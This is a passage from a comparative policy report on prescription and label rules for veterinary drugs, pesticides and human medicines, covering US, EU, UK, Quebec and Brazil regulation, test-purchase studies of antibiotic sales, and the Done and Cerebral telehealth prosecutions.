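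The federal definition governs extra-label use. For drugs used as labelled, states set their own requirements, and they differ on whether a vet can form the relationship by video. The American Veterinary Medical Association opposes this, although it accepts remote advice in an emergency. Its *Telehealth and the VCPR* quotes the association's model law, which rules out a relationship formed "solely by telephonic or other electronic means". According to *What States Allow Online Vet Prescriptions*, from the pet-care site Dogster, eight states and the District of Columbia allow it, usually with limits on prescriptions.

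Those limits vary widely by state. California does not let vets form the relationship through an audio call or a questionnaire alone, according to AVMA's *VCPR requirements fuel state legislative activity*. The state caps remote antimicrobial prescriptions at 14 days and forbids a refill without an examination or a visit. The vet must also know what emergency care is available near the animal and be able to give the client a list of nearby vets, according to the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Idaho lets vets form the relationship remotely but bars them from prescribing anything. Vermont has few restrictions and keeps a registry through which vets from other states can treat animals there.

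The Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1286* (2026) amends the state's law on remote veterinary relationships, which excludes animals used in commercial food production. Massachusetts, Michigan, New Hampshire and Rhode Island also considered bills in 2026 to permit remote relationships, according to the American Pet Products Association's *The Future of Veterinary Care*. The association, which represents companies that sell to pet owners, supports the change.

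The best argument for remote care is that some animals may otherwise get no care at all. *The patchwork quilt of state veterinary telehealth laws*, from AAHA, the body that accredits American animal hospitals, describes the profession as divided on the issue. Even in a permissive state, the federal definition applies to extra-label use. A vet who has met a dog only on video may be able to prescribe a drug approved for dogs, but is not allowed to prescribe trazodone, a human antidepressant that vets often use to calm anxious dogs, because any use of a human drug in a dog is extra-label.

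### When a vet may depart from the label

Before 1994, American vets had no general legal right to use a drug outside its label, but the FDA published criteria under which it would normally not act against such use. The Animal Medicinal Drug Use Clarification Act of 1994 (AMDUCA) turned most of these criteria into law, according to the FDA's *CPG Sec. 615.115 Extralabel Use of Medicated Feeds for Minor Species* (2019). Unlike doctors, who are generally free to depart from the label, vets may do so only under listed conditions.

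Under the regulations, extra-label use is any departure from a drug's approved label, including a different species, disease, dose, frequency or route. It is allowed only if the FDA has approved the drug for some human or animal use, a vet orders the treatment within a valid veterinarian-client-patient relationship, and the animal's health is threatened or it may suffer or die without treatment. A vet cannot use a drug this way just to make an animal grow faster.

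Animals that people eat need more protection. Suppose a goat has pneumonia and the vet wants to use an antibiotic approved only for cattle. The vet must:

1. check whether an approved animal drug with the same active ingredient, in the right form and strength, already carries this use on its label, and use it unless it is clinically ineffective;
2. make a careful diagnosis;
3. set a substantially longer withdrawal period, with scientific support;
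4. make sure that the farm can identify the treated goat;
5. take steps to ensure that the farm observes the withdrawal period and that no illegal residue reaches food.

A vet may not give a human drug to a food animal if a drug approved for food animals would work, even if only off-label. The vet must also keep records for two years showing the drug, condition treated, species, dose, length of treatment, number of animals and withdrawal time.

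The third item on the list is probably the hardest, because the cattle label gives no withdrawal time for goats and the regulation gives no formula for working one out. The FDA may set safe residue levels for extra-label uses, but the official list of these levels was still empty as of August 2026. Vets can instead ask the Food Animal Residue Avoidance Databank, a federally funded university programme that estimates withdrawal times from published data.

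The FDA prohibits some uses of drugs regardless of the vet's judgment. It bans any extra-label use in food animals of chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that can cause a fatal blood disorder in people. In a 1997 order, it added fluoroquinolones and glycopeptides, two antibiotic classes that matter in human medicine. Under narrower bans, vets may not give the painkiller phenylbutazone to female dairy cattle aged 20 months or older, or human flu drugs to chickens, turkeys and ducks.

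Vets may give cephalosporins, another important class of antibiotics, to cattle, pigs, chickens and turkeys for a disease that the label doesn't list, but they must keep to the approved dose, route, frequency and duration for that kind of animal. According to the FDA's *Extralabel Use and Antimicrobials*, the rule exempts cephapirin, an older member of the class, and minor food species such as ducks and rabbits. Federal pesticide law similarly holds users to the listed crop but often lets them treat an unlisted pest. Regulators can evidently decide which of a label's limits an expert may override.

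### Medicated feed and the end of over-the-counter farm antibiotics

AMDUCA does not allow extra-label use in feed, so a vet may not mix an unlisted dose into a cow's ration even when it would be lawful to inject the same dose. This is probably because one batch of feed can medicate thousands of animals, and a farmer cannot control how much each one eats.

When a drug in animal feed needs veterinary oversight, a vet writes a veterinary feed directive. The eCFR's *New Animal Drugs for Use in Animal Feeds* (1975) requires the directive to list the client, the premises, the drug, the kind and approximate number of animals, the reason for treatment, the drug level in the feed, the duration and the withdrawal time. The directive must also state that extra-label use is not permitted. It expires after six months at most, and refills are allowed only if the drug's approval provides for them.

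The vet, the feed distributor and the farmer must each keep a copy of the directive for two years, and the FDA can inspect all three. If one distributor sells to another, the buyer must promise in writing not to ship the feed to a farm that has no directive. An inspector can therefore compare what the vet ordered with what the distributor sold and what the farm received.

The feed directive comes closer than any other American medicine rule to binding prescribers to the label. A qualified vet who has visited the farm must still decide whether the animals need treatment, but may order only what the label allows. This causes trouble with fish and game birds, because few drugs are approved for these species and injecting every fish in a pond is impractical. The FDA's 2019 guide therefore makes an unofficial exception for minor species, describing conditions under which the agency will generally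 not act against extra-label feed.

Most farm antibiotics came under veterinary control before the 2023 change. An earlier programme, completed by January 2017, put medically important antimicrobials in feed under veterinary feed directives and made those in drinking water prescription-only. It covered about 96% of the medically important antimicrobials used in animals, according to Today's Veterinary Business, a trade publication. The 2023 change covered the remaining 4% or so, such as injections and tablets. Manufacturers could either relabel a product or give up its approval, and FDA reported that every affected company did one or the other. The agency therefore did not have to contest each product separately.

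### Europe's cascade and Britain's qualified sellers

Regulation 2019/6, the European Union's law on veterinary medicines, has applied since January 2022. A vet may issue a prescription only after a clinical examination "or any other proper assessment" of the animal or group. That wording leaves room for remote prescribing, and member states differ on how much they allow. All antimicrobials need a prescription, which is valid for five days, so a farmer in the EU can't save one for the next outbreak. An American feed directive can last about 180 days. The regulation also forbids using antimicrobials routinely or to make up for poor hygiene or overcrowding.

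If no authorised product exists for a condition, a vet in the EU may work down a ranked list called the cascade, under "direct personal responsibility". For a farm animal on land, the vet first considers veterinary medicines authorised for food animals in the same country or elsewhere in the EU, including those for other species or diseases. The vet then considers products authorised in the same country for non-food animals with the same condition, then human medicines, and finally a medicine that a pharmacist or vet prepares specially.

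Under the cascade, the vet generally sets the withdrawal period for meat by multiplying the longest period on the product's label by at least 1.5. If the goat's antibiotic has a 10-day period for cattle, the goat can't be slaughtered for meat for at least 15 days. If the product isn't authorised for any food animal, the minimum for meat is 28 days. Because the multiplier is fixed regardless of how quickly goats clear the drug, the resulting period may be too long or too short. But a farmer or an inspector can easily check whether a period meets this rule, which they can't do when the rule only requires it to be "substantially extended".

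The UK lets some people who are not vets prescribe for animals. A suitably qualified person must have passed an examination in animal medicines, joined an official register and kept up training. They often work at a farm supplier, a saddlery or a pet shop. They may prescribe from a middle category of medicines that includes many wormers for sheep, cattle and horses, and they may sell certain flea and worm treatments for pets. They do not have to examine the animal, but they must advise the buyer on safe use and be satisfied that whoever gives the medicine is competent.

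These less qualified advisors may prescribe only from a limited list of products, which excludes antibiotics, and only for the uses on the label. The law allows only vets to depart from the label, under a set of rules called the cascade, so a farmer whose problem doesn't fit the label has to call a vet. These limits do not address sales incentives, and the person recommending a wormer often works for the shop that sells it.

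### How far the label binds

| Regime | Does the label bind the decision? | What applies outside the label |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides, US | Yes, for the user, with the exceptions in FIFRA | Government permission, such as an emergency exemption |
| Human medicines, US | No, for the prescriber; the manufacturer may not promote other uses | State licence, malpractice law, the pharmacist's check and insurers' rules |
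| Animal medicines outside feed, US | Yes, unless the vet meets AMDUCA's conditions | VCPR, diagnosis, longer withdrawal, records and a list of banned uses |
| Medicated feed, US | Yes | Nothing in law; FDA tolerance for some minor species |
| Animal medicines, EU | Yes, unless the vet uses the cascade | A ranked list of alternatives and minimum withdrawal periods |
| Suitably qualified persons, UK | Yes | Referral to a vet |

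Rules on following the label tend to be stricter where other people bear the risk and nobody examines each case. Pesticide drifts onto neighbours and drugs in medicated feed end up in meat, so the authorities mostly keep the power to grant exceptions for both. Patients usually bear the risk of their own medicines, and a doctor has considered their history, so the law lets the doctor decide when to depart from the label.

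Human antibiotics don't fit this pattern. Resistant bacteria can spread from patients as well as from farms, but an American doctor may prescribe an antibiotic off-label without meeting any of the conditions that a vet must meet to do so for a goat.

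## Have pesticide advice rules worked?

Governments mostly track rules on pesticide advice by counting licences, forms and inspections. Those counts can improve while growers keep using the same product at the same rate. Quebec has published figures on both paperwork and sales, and they are probably the best evidence that a rule about advice can reduce the use of a pesticide. They also show how easily growers can switch to a similar one.

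### California: many inspections, little about advice

California licenses its advisers strictly and collects monthly reports of what growers spray, yet it is hard to tell whether the licence improves recommendations. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *DPR Highlights 2024-2026* lists the state's 2025 inspections as 155 of pesticides on sale, 50 of producers' premises and 433 to oversee the counties' enforcement. These totals don't measure how often advisers recommended a use that the label forbids or gave advice without writing it down.

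Counties do most of the inspecting, and the state now has a public dashboard of their inspections and enforcement actions. But a low count of violations by advisers would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that advisers write good recommendations or that inspectors seldom read them.

The state can suspend or revoke an adviser's licence, and counties can impose fines. The department has proposed raising these fines, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The two most serious classes of violation would carry fines of up to $15,000, with minimums of $3,000 and $1,200. Fines for the next class would be $300 to $3,000, and those for the lowest would stay at $50 to $400. A $50 fine is unlikely to deter an adviser who earns more than that from one sale. For the two most serious classes, counties would also have to consider an offender's record across the whole state. Otherwise,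 an adviser registered in several counties could look like a first offender in each.

Advisers' written recommendations in California already name the adviser's business and the criteria for treatment. A county could collect a few hundred of them and check whether advisers who work for dealers recommend spraying at lower mite counts than independent advisers do. This comparison would reveal more about the effect of commissions than inspections could.

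### Quebec: no sale without an agronomist

In 2018, Quebec banned farmers from buying or using atrazine, a weedkiller for corn, unless an agronomist had justified and prescribed it. In 2019 it extended the rule to chlorpyrifos, an insecticide used mainly on vegetables, and to three neonicotinoids, insecticides that many scientists blame for harming bees. The rule also covers neonicotinoid-coated seeds of eight crops. Only members of the Ordre des agronomes du Québec, the profession's regulatory body, may sign the justifications and prescriptions.

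The agronomist first writes a justification, a 23-item analysis of the problem and the alternatives. The agronomist then prescribes a listed pesticide only if it still seems necessary, and the prescription lets the farmer buy it. The extra advice costs an estimated $500 to $700 per farm each year. Quebec pays 85% of the cost of advice on integrated pest management, and about 4,000 farms a year have used this support, according to *La justification agronomique*, a progress report by the province's environment ministry (then MELCC, now MELCCFP).

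Total sales of the listed pesticides fell by 82% between 2019 and 2023, although sales of one neonicotinoid, thiamethoxam, rose from 1,022 kg to 1,470 kg. The figures below are retail sales in kilograms of active ingredient, from MELCCFP's *Bilan des ventes de pesticides au Québec* (2025).

| Pesticide | 2019 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrazine | 19,862 | 3,027 | −85% |
| Chlorpyrifos | 5,943 | 615 | −90% |
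| Neonicotinoids applied to crops | 3,035 | 1,416 | −53% |
| Neonicotinoids on seeds | 626 | 200 | −68% |
| Total | 29,466 | 5,258 | −82% |

The table starts too late to show the largest changes. Wholesalers sold 138,378 kg of atrazine in 2017 and 4,466 kg in 2023, a fall of 97%. In 2015, Quebec's farmers planted neonicotinoid-coated seed on all of their corn land and half of their soybean land. By 2019 those shares had fallen to about 2% and 1%, and by 2023 almost nobody planted it.

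Some of this fall would have happened without the rule. Atrazine sales were already falling before 2018. Health Canada, the federal regulator, banned sales of chlorpyrifos from December 2022, although excluding it from the table only reduces the total fall from 82% to 80%. Farmers may also have stocked up on atrazine in 2017 or bought it later in Ontario, and neither would show up in Quebec's sales figures.

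River samples suggest that use did fall. Giroux (2022), in *Présence de pesticides dans l'eau au Québec*, compared 2018–2020 samples from four rivers in corn and soybean areas with samples from 2015–2017. Typical atrazine concentrations had dropped almost to the limit of detection. Neonicotinoid concentrations also fell, and in three of the rivers they exceeded the long-term safety limit for aquatic life less often. However, between 54% and 99% of samples, depending on the river, still exceeded a limit for at least one pesticide.

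Giroux thought the rule probably explained part of the improvement, but unusually dry springs might have helped. *Pesticides dans les cours d'eau*, by the farmers' union UPA, dates the decline in neonicotinoids from 2016, two years before the rule began. *Pesticides dans les cours d'eau en milieu agricole au Québec*, a leaflet for the public from the ministry (MELCCFP), attributes the improvement mostly to the rule. Giroux's more cautious view seems right, because every river in the comparison was in Quebec and had the same rule. But the size and speed of the fall in sales are hard to explain without the rule.

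### What Quebec's growers used instead

Corn growers largely replaced neonicotinoid seed coatings with diamides, a different family of insecticides. The ministry confirmed the switch by surveying seed companies in 2019 and 2021. It considers diamides as toxic to health and the environment as neonicotinoids, according to MELCCFP's *Réglementation des semences enrobées de néonicotinoïdes au Québec* (2024), a briefing that the Vermont legislature has published. Until 2025, nobody needed an agronomist's signature to buy diamide-coated seed.

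The switch soon affected the rivers. Giroux found chlorantraniliprole, a diamide, in at least 99% of samples, and its concentrations were rising in all four rivers. In one river, 13% of the 2020 samples exceeded the safety limit for the chemical.

This is more disappointing because most growers probably needed neither coating. The MELCCFP briefing cites studies in which insecticide-coated seed was unjustified in 90% of cases and did not improve yields. The rule had made growers justify using a named chemical, but it would have been better to ask whether the seed needed an insecticide at all.

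Something similar may have happened with weedkillers. Sales of mesotrione, another herbicide used on corn, rose from 17,905 kg in 2018 to 32,945 kg in 2023. That increase is small compared with the drop in atrazine sales, but farmers apply mesotrione at much lower doses, so comparing weights understates how many fields the added mesotrione could treat.

Total pesticide use barely changed. Sales for crops, excluding seed coatings, were 3.96 million kg in 2017 and 3.75 million in 2023. MELCCFP also publishes two indicators that estimate the health and environmental risks from these products, with the 2006–2008 average set at 100. Between 2017 and 2023, the health indicator fell from 91 to 89, while the environmental indicator rose from 103 to 111. Three diamides contributed 2.5 points to the environmental indicator in 2017 and 8.8 in 2023. The indicators fluctuate from year to year, and the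 ministry attributes the longer-run increases mainly to fungicides, so the diamides explain only part of the change. But the rule clearly did not make Quebec's farming less dependent on pesticides overall.

Quebec responded by widening the rule. Since August 1, 2025, growers have needed a prescription for seed of the eight crops if it is coated with any insecticide, according to Agri-Réseau, a farm information service. In Seed World's *Quebec is About to Make Treated Seed a Controlled Substance*, Jean-François Patenaude, an agronomist at the industry group Réseau Végétal Québec, warns that this could cause serious pest problems. Quebec's crop insurance covers damage from seedling pests, which reduces the risk to growers who plant seed without an insecticide coating, but it can be difficult to prove that insects caused a poor stand of corn.

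### Who signed, and how well

Quebec's prescriptions for atrazine fell from 1,530 in 2018 to 832 in 2019 and 260 in 2020, even though agronomists who worked for pesticide sellers signed 94% of the province's prescriptions in 2018 and 80% in 2019.

The justifications were poor at first. Inspectors collected 381 of them from farms and checked whether the 23 items were present, without judging whether the advice was right. They sent a document to the Ordre if one of seven fundamental items or any three items were missing or incomplete. In 2019, they sent documents by 67 of the 83 agronomists they checked who worked for sellers (81%), but by only 18 of the 41 who worked for advisory clubs or other employers (44%).

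By 2021 the difference had disappeared, with 31% for sellers' agronomists and 33% for the others, though those figures were preliminary and covered only 22 people. The Ordre had opened 187 investigation files by March 2021. It closed 78 with firm warnings, sent 34 to its inspection committee and was still investigating the rest. Three agronomists had to stop writing justifications and prescriptions until they completed further training.

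The justifications may have improved because agronomists learned to think harder about each field, or just because they learned to fill in the form. The item on possible alternatives is the best evidence of which, because it is the hardest to complete without thinking. It was still deficient in 24% of justifications when almost every other item had become satisfactory.

### Brazil: a prescription for everything

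Brazil's rule is much broader. Under a 1989 law and its 2002 decree, dealers could sell a pesticide to a user only on a prescription from a legally qualified professional. A new law replaced the 1989 one in December 2023 but kept the prescription requirement.

Martini, Romão and colleagues (2016), in *Uso da prescrição de agrotóxicos no Brasil*, examined 4,402 pesticide prescriptions that professionals around Tubarão, in the southern state of Santa Catarina, issued in March 2014. A small number of people had signed them, for farms scattered across several municipalities. The researchers concluded that most were "counter" prescriptions, in which the farmer described the problem in the shop and the technician or even the salesperson named a product. They inferred this from the distances and the number of prescriptions, without observing the signatories, but it is difficult to see how so few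 people could have visited so many farms.

The seller usually paid the professional and printed the form with its own logo. Staff typed in a product and a quantity, and software filled in other fields, including the crop, the area and the safety advice. This sometimes produced absurd prescriptions, such as ones for crops that were out of season or for treating dozens of hectares with a backpack sprayer. Others were illegible, so a farmer could not have learned the dose from them.

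These sales formally complied with the central rule, because each pesticide had a prescription. But the prescription had become part of the sale, and nobody had used it to decide whether the field needed treatment. The missing diagnosis mattered because about a third of the pesticides on the forms belonged to the most toxic class.

Inspectors could hardly have caught this by reading the prescriptions, because Santa Catarina produced around a million a year, on paper. The researchers entered about 70 an hour into their database, so entering a year's worth would have taken more than 14,000 hours. The state's authorities had agreed in 2012 to build an electronic system, but it was not yet running.

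Training was another weakness. In a later survey of 206 final-year agronomy students at Brazilian public universities, almost a quarter said nobody had taught them about the agronomic prescription.

Inspection seemed to help in one region. Ritter (2016) used state records to compare a growing season there before inspectors and guidance arrived with the season after. Farms had fewer violations, farmers departed from their prescriptions less often, and professionals made far fewer errors in issuing them. The study covered only two seasons and had no comparison region, so the improvements may have had other causes. It also measured compliance with prescriptions, which helps only if the diagnosis is correct.

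Brazil's professional council for engineers and agronomists has since tried to restore that diagnosis. Confea's *Resolução No 1.149 de 28 de março de 2025* (2025) provides for sanctions against members who prescribe without an adequate diagnosis or for purely commercial ends. It also lets members prescribe for a pest that the label doesn't list, if the use is consistent with the health agency's approved monograph for that crop. They must record their technical reasons and take responsibility for monitoring the effects. These conditions are sensible, but an inspector would still need a way to tell a real diagnosis from one that software had filled in.

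### France and the European Union: separating advice from sales

France tried to remove the commission from pesticide advice. From January 2021, it banned companies from both selling pesticides and giving farmers individual advice on them. Most distributors chose to keep selling. Farmers also had to get strategic advice on reducing their pesticide use twice every five years, from an advisor independent of any seller. But they could still buy a product from a cooperative without consulting anyone first.

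A 2023 National Assembly review concluded that separating pesticide sales from advice had not worked. Few farmers had received the strategic advice, and there were too few independent advisors to give it. Sellers' staff still talked to customers about what to spray. Because the law now barred them from giving this advice, they had good reason not to write it down, which left less of a record than before.

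In August 2025, France let distributors advise farmers again and made the strategic advice optional, but manufacturers still may not advise. France's experience doesn't prove that sellers give good advice, because the government removed farmers' usual advisors before enough others were available, then relaxed the rules after less than five years.

Evidence for the EU as a whole is thinner still. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2020 that the Union had made limited progress in measuring and reducing pesticide risks. The available statistics on sales and use were too coarse to show whether the policy was succeeding. Farmers were legally required to practise integrated pest management, but their subsidies did not depend on it. Later that year, the European Commission reported that fewer than one in three member states had reviewed their national pesticide plans within the five-year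 deadline. Governments had trained and certified millions of people under the directive, but the effect on how much they sprayed was unknown.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a pesticide regulation that would have made professional users consult an independent advisor at least once a year. Parliament rejected the whole regulation in 2023, and the Commission withdrew it.

### Why one signature counted and another didn't

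Quebec and Brazil both required a professional to sign for a farmer's pesticides, and in both places sellers employed most of the professionals who signed. But Quebec's agronomists wrote 1,963 prescriptions in all of 2019, while professionals around Tubarão, in Brazil, wrote more than twice as many in a month. An agronomist with a dozen cases can visit the fields, and an inspector can read a meaningful share of the prescriptions when there are so few.

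Refusing a prescription also cost sellers less in Quebec than it does in Brazil. A Quebec agronomist who declined to prescribe atrazine could suggest another weedkiller, so the employer could still make a sale. In Brazil, every pesticide needs a prescription, so refusing one usually means turning the customer away. This difference probably explains why Quebec's sellers tolerated the rule and why so many growers ended up with substitutes.

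The MELCCFP briefing also describes agronomists as reluctant to recommend the listed products for fear of blame. Some of the fall in use may therefore have come from caution or inconvenience rather than better diagnosis. This may not matter much for products that growers rarely need, but an advisor who avoids recommending a product they sometimes need badly could do real harm.

Independence from sellers seems to matter less than these conditions, at least for reducing the use of a few named products. Quebec achieved a large reduction without it, and France's separation of advice from sales did not control any purchase. But a seller's agronomist still earns the employer money by replacing atrazine with another product, and earns it nothing by advising a grower not to treat the field. So commissions probably matter most when the best advice is to buy nothing, which Quebec's original rule rarely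 tested. The 2025 rule on coated seed will be a better test because growers can no longer avoid the agronomist by choosing a different insecticide.

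## Have prescription rules worked?

Prescription rules are easier to test than rules about pesticide advice. A researcher can ask for an antibiotic at a pharmacy without a prescription and see whether the pharmacy sells it. In many countries it usually does. After Greece and Saudi Arabia began enforcing their rules, most of the pharmacies tested refused. But people who can no longer buy an antibiotic without a prescription may get it through a doctor instead.

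### Asking for an antibiotic

In a test purchase, someone poses as a customer to see whether the seller follows a rule. Private detectives did this in banks and shops in the 1940s to catch employees who stole, according to *Simulated patient methodology for the investigation of community pharmacy practice*, and researchers have since used it to test pharmacies in at least 52 countries.

*Over-the-counter sale of antibiotics during COVID-19 outbreak by community pharmacies* describes a typical arrangement from Madinah, Saudi Arabia. Nine pharmacy students learned a standard scenario and visited each pharmacy in pairs. One talked to the pharmacist while the other posed as a separate customer and listened. The listener then helped fill in the form. The pharmacists didn't know about the study, so they had no reason to behave better than usual.

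A tester who asks for a drug by name learns only whether the pharmacy will sell it. A tester who describes symptoms and lets the staff choose also learns whether they will recommend a medicine they have no authority to prescribe.

*Global access to antibiotics without prescription in community pharmacies* (Auta, Hadi and colleagues, 2018) pooled 38 studies from 24 countries, covering 8,085 requests or consultations. All the countries except Thailand required a prescription for antibiotics. Pharmacy staff supplied antibiotics without a prescription 62% of the time. The figure was 78% when the tester named the drug and 58% when the tester described symptoms.

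The staff rarely made the checks that a prescriber should make. In consultations that ended with an antibiotic, they asked about allergies 32% of the time and about other medicines 12% of the time. Four of the studies recorded whether staff asked women with symptoms of a urinary infection if they were pregnant. Staff asked at most 23% of these women, although pharmacies often supplied fluoroquinolones for these infections and the safety of those drugs in pregnancy has not been fully established.

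The 62% average is a poor guide to any particular country. When testers described symptoms, the rate ranged from 8% in a Zimbabwean study to 94% in an Indian one. Chance explained almost none of the variation between studies. The pooled rate was lower in studies from 2011–2017 (56%) than in those from 2000–2005 (80%), but the two groups of studies were often done in different places. A later review of 162 studies from 52 countries found a rate of 63% and no improvement over two decades.

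### What a test purchase misses

Some recent results are worse than the average. For *Antibiotic dispensing without a prescription across community pharmacies* (2025), Do, Quan and colleagues sent a tester with cold symptoms to 352 randomly chosen pharmacies in Ho Chi Minh City in 2023. The pharmacies sold an antibiotic on 83% of visits, although antibiotics do nothing for a cold.

A study's choice of symptoms can determine whether it finds that pharmacies comply. *Prevalence and Associated Factors for Purchasing Antibiotics Without a Prescription Among Patients* summarises a South African study of 34 pharmacies in which privately owned ones sold antibiotics without a prescription in 80% of cases. They did so for urinary infections but never for coughs and colds, so a study that used only colds would have found perfect compliance. Corporate chain pharmacies sold none without a prescription.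 One possible reason is that owners keep the profit from a sale, while chain employees could lose their jobs over it.

People also get antibiotics from sources that test purchases don't cover. In a 2026 survey, *Factors associated with inappropriate antibiotic use in South African communities*, 22.8% of respondents reported getting antibiotics without a prescription, more than test purchases in South Africa had suggested. Some of these antibiotics may have been tablets left over from a relative's infection.

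*The Quality of Advice Provided by Pharmacists to Patients*, an Australian study that used the same method, lists other weaknesses. Each visit captures one member of staff at one moment, the student may act the part badly, and nobody learns what would have happened to a real patient. For judging prescription rules, the biggest gap is probably that the method leaves out doctors. A pharmacist who refuses to sell an antibiotic for a cold has obeyed the law, but the customer may go to a clinic and return an hour later with a prescription for the same drug.

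### Greece and Saudi Arabia start to enforce

Greece has banned the sale of medicines without a prescription since 1973. In 2008, researchers in Athens tried to buy amoxicillin-clavulanate, a common antibiotic, without a prescription and succeeded every time. They also got ciprofloxacin, which required an extra form from the doctor, at 53% of pharmacies. In 2020, a new law allowed pharmacies to dispense antibiotics only on an electronic prescription. The law didn't change the penalties, but pharmacists' associations warned their members to expect inspections.

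For *Dispensing of antibiotics without prescription in the metropolitan area of Athens, Greece* (2023), Kopsidas, Kokkinidou and colleagues then sent five volunteers to 110 pharmacies. One pharmacy sold amoxicillin-clavulanate without a prescription, and none sold ciprofloxacin. Customers could still buy blood pressure drugs, statins and contraceptives without a prescription at the same pharmacies, although the 1973 ban covered those too. The electronic record or the threat of inspection seems to explain why pharmacists followed the rule for antibiotics, but the study can't show which. It also didn't measure whether doctors began writing more antibiotic prescriptions.

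Saudi Arabia provides some evidence on whether prescription rules work. Its pharmacists faced no penalty for selling antibiotics without a prescription until May 2018, when the health ministry began to enforce a law with fines of up to $27,000, up to six months in prison and loss of the pharmacist's licence. In test purchases reported in *Public Perception Toward Ministry of Health Regulations for Antibiotic Dispensing*, pharmacists supplied antibiotics on 96.6% of visits for a sore throat and 87.7% of visits for a urinary infection before enforcement. Afterwards, the rates were 12.1% and 5.2%.

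Total use fell only slightly after enforcement began. *Restriction on antimicrobial dispensing without prescription on a national level* (Al-Jedai, Almogbel and colleagues, 2022) compared pharmacy sales in the year before enforcement with the year after. Sales of antibiotics and a few similar drugs fell by 9%, from 34.5 million units to 31.3 million. They dropped sharply for two to four months and then climbed back towards their old level. Meanwhile, claims to one large insurer for these drugs rose by 16%.

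The most likely explanation is that many customers went to a doctor and got an antibiotic anyway. That may still have been an improvement, because a doctor might have asked about allergies or chosen a better drug, neither of which would be visible in sales figures. But if the aim was to slow resistance by reducing antibiotic use, the rule achieved little in its first year.

Prescription rules for antibiotics worked better in other countries. *A National Survey of Dispensing Practice and Customer Knowledge on Antibiotic Use* cites a study that found amoxicillin sales in Brazil fell by about 30% after the country required pharmacies to keep copies of antibiotic prescriptions. Kopsidas and colleagues note that Chile cut antibiotic sales by 43% by enforcing existing laws. Brazil's antibiotic rule may have worked better than its pesticide prescriptions because a pharmacy doesn't usually employ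 the doctor who signs the prescription.

### Buying medicines online

Most websites that sell medicines appear to be illegal. Persson, Troein and colleagues (2025) put the share at around 95% in *Using the advantages and avoiding the risks*, but they surveyed Swedish buyers and did not count websites themselves. The figure also counts a site with no customers the same as one with a million, so the illegal share of purchases could be much smaller.

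*Assessing knowledge, attitudes, and practices and demand-side interventions* summarises Hungarian research which found that only 7% of online pharmacies required a prescription. When the researchers placed test orders, 85% arrived, and the drugs were more contaminated and of lower quality than authorised ones. Medicine bought from such a site may be wrong for the buyer's illness and may also not be what the packet claims.

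Britain's online antibiotic market seems to have become more orderly. *Online availability of antibiotics from within the UK* compared 20 sites found in 2016 with 20 from 2023. Only 5 of the 2016 sites had registered with the General Pharmaceutical Council, the pharmacy regulator, while all 20 of the 2023 sites had registered and required a prescription. The researchers found the 2023 sites through Google and Yahoo, so illegal sellers may have moved to places an ordinary search doesn't reach.

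A British online pharmacy can both prescribe a medicine and sell it. *The characteristics and operations of “online pharmacies” investigated in relation to medicines* examined 116 sites during the coronavirus pandemic. Among those that sold prescription-only medicines, 38 of the 42 registered sites did not ask customers for an existing prescription, compared with 47 of the 66 unregistered ones. The registered sites mostly supplied the prescriber themselves, as 44 of all 47 offered an online consultation, compared with 16 of the 69 unregistered sites. This is legal, but the business that decides whether a customer needs a medicine also profits from selling it.

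Legal online prescribing can also leave a patient's primary care provider unaware of what the patient is taking. *The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'* (Semuels, 2026) describes an elderly American whose blood pressure kept dropping. His primary care provider, Chad Wittekind, changed one dose and added another drug, but neither helped. After many questions and appointments, Wittekind learned that the patient had been taking an erectile-dysfunction drug from a telehealth site.

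### Done Global and Cerebral

Done Global and Cerebral were American companies that sold online mental health care by monthly subscription. During the pandemic, while the in-person rule for controlled drugs was suspended, clinicians at both companies prescribed stimulants such as Adderall for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Unlike unregistered websites, these clinicians were licensed.

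The digital health company Done spent more than $40 million on social media advertisements. It capped first appointments at half the usual length and pressed clinicians to diagnose ADHD, according to the trial evidence in IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026). After the first diagnosis, software generated a message that the patient wanted a refill, and a clinician signed the prescription. Some clinicians signed one every 30 seconds and earned up to $60,000 a month. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and a few prescriptions continued after the patient had died.

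David Brody, Done's clinical president, prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 people without evaluating any of them or opening their records. Done fired or refused to hire clinicians who wouldn't take part, and it forbade clinicians to discharge patients. Three mothers testified that they had warned the company to stop prescribing to their children and that it had ignored them.

Pharmacists eventually acted as a second check. In 2022, national pharmacy chains began to block Done's prescriptions. Done's founder and chief executive, Ruthia He, set up another company to get around the blocks.

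Cerebral's targets were more explicit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million*, the company tried from May 2021 to get 95% of patients on its medication plans a prescription after their first 30-minute visit. No medical evidence supported that target, and Cerebral knew the target might push clinicians to prescribe unnecessarily. It still paid bonuses to supervisors whose teams raised their prescription rate. It also planned for all or nearly all patients whose only condition was ADHD to get stimulants, and considered "flags" and "strikes" for clinicians who fell short.

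At Cerebral, even a safeguard became a financial incentive. The company paid clinicians an extra $10 to check the state database of controlled-drug prescriptions when a patient had ADHD, but nothing for the same check for other patients.

| Defendant | Legal outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthia He, founder and chief executive of Done | Guilty in November 2025 of conspiracy to distribute controlled substances, four counts of distribution, conspiracy to commit health care fraud and conspiracy to obstruct justice | Six years in prison and a $1 million fine |
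| David Brody, clinical president of Done | Guilty in November 2025 of the same charges except obstruction | Two years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Cerebral | Non-prosecution agreement in November 2024, with no conviction | Forfeiture of $3,652,000; a further fine of $2,922,000, deferred because the company couldn't pay and due to lapse if it complies |

Several other Done executives and clinicians pleaded guilty, according to HMP Global Learning Network (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice has also indicted Done and its medical practice, alleging that the company arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million stimulant pills and took in over $100 million. Cerebral cooperated with investigators, dismissed its chief executive and stopped prescribing controlled drugs in October 2022.

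Requiring an in-person visit would have slowed Done's growth, but it wouldn't have fixed the refills, which came after the diagnosis. The courts punished Done's leaders severely, though only after the company had distributed 37 million pills. A regulator could have seen the problem much earlier from how Done paid its clinicians, or from how many prescriptions each one signed in an hour, but not from their licences.

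### American farm antibiotics after 2017

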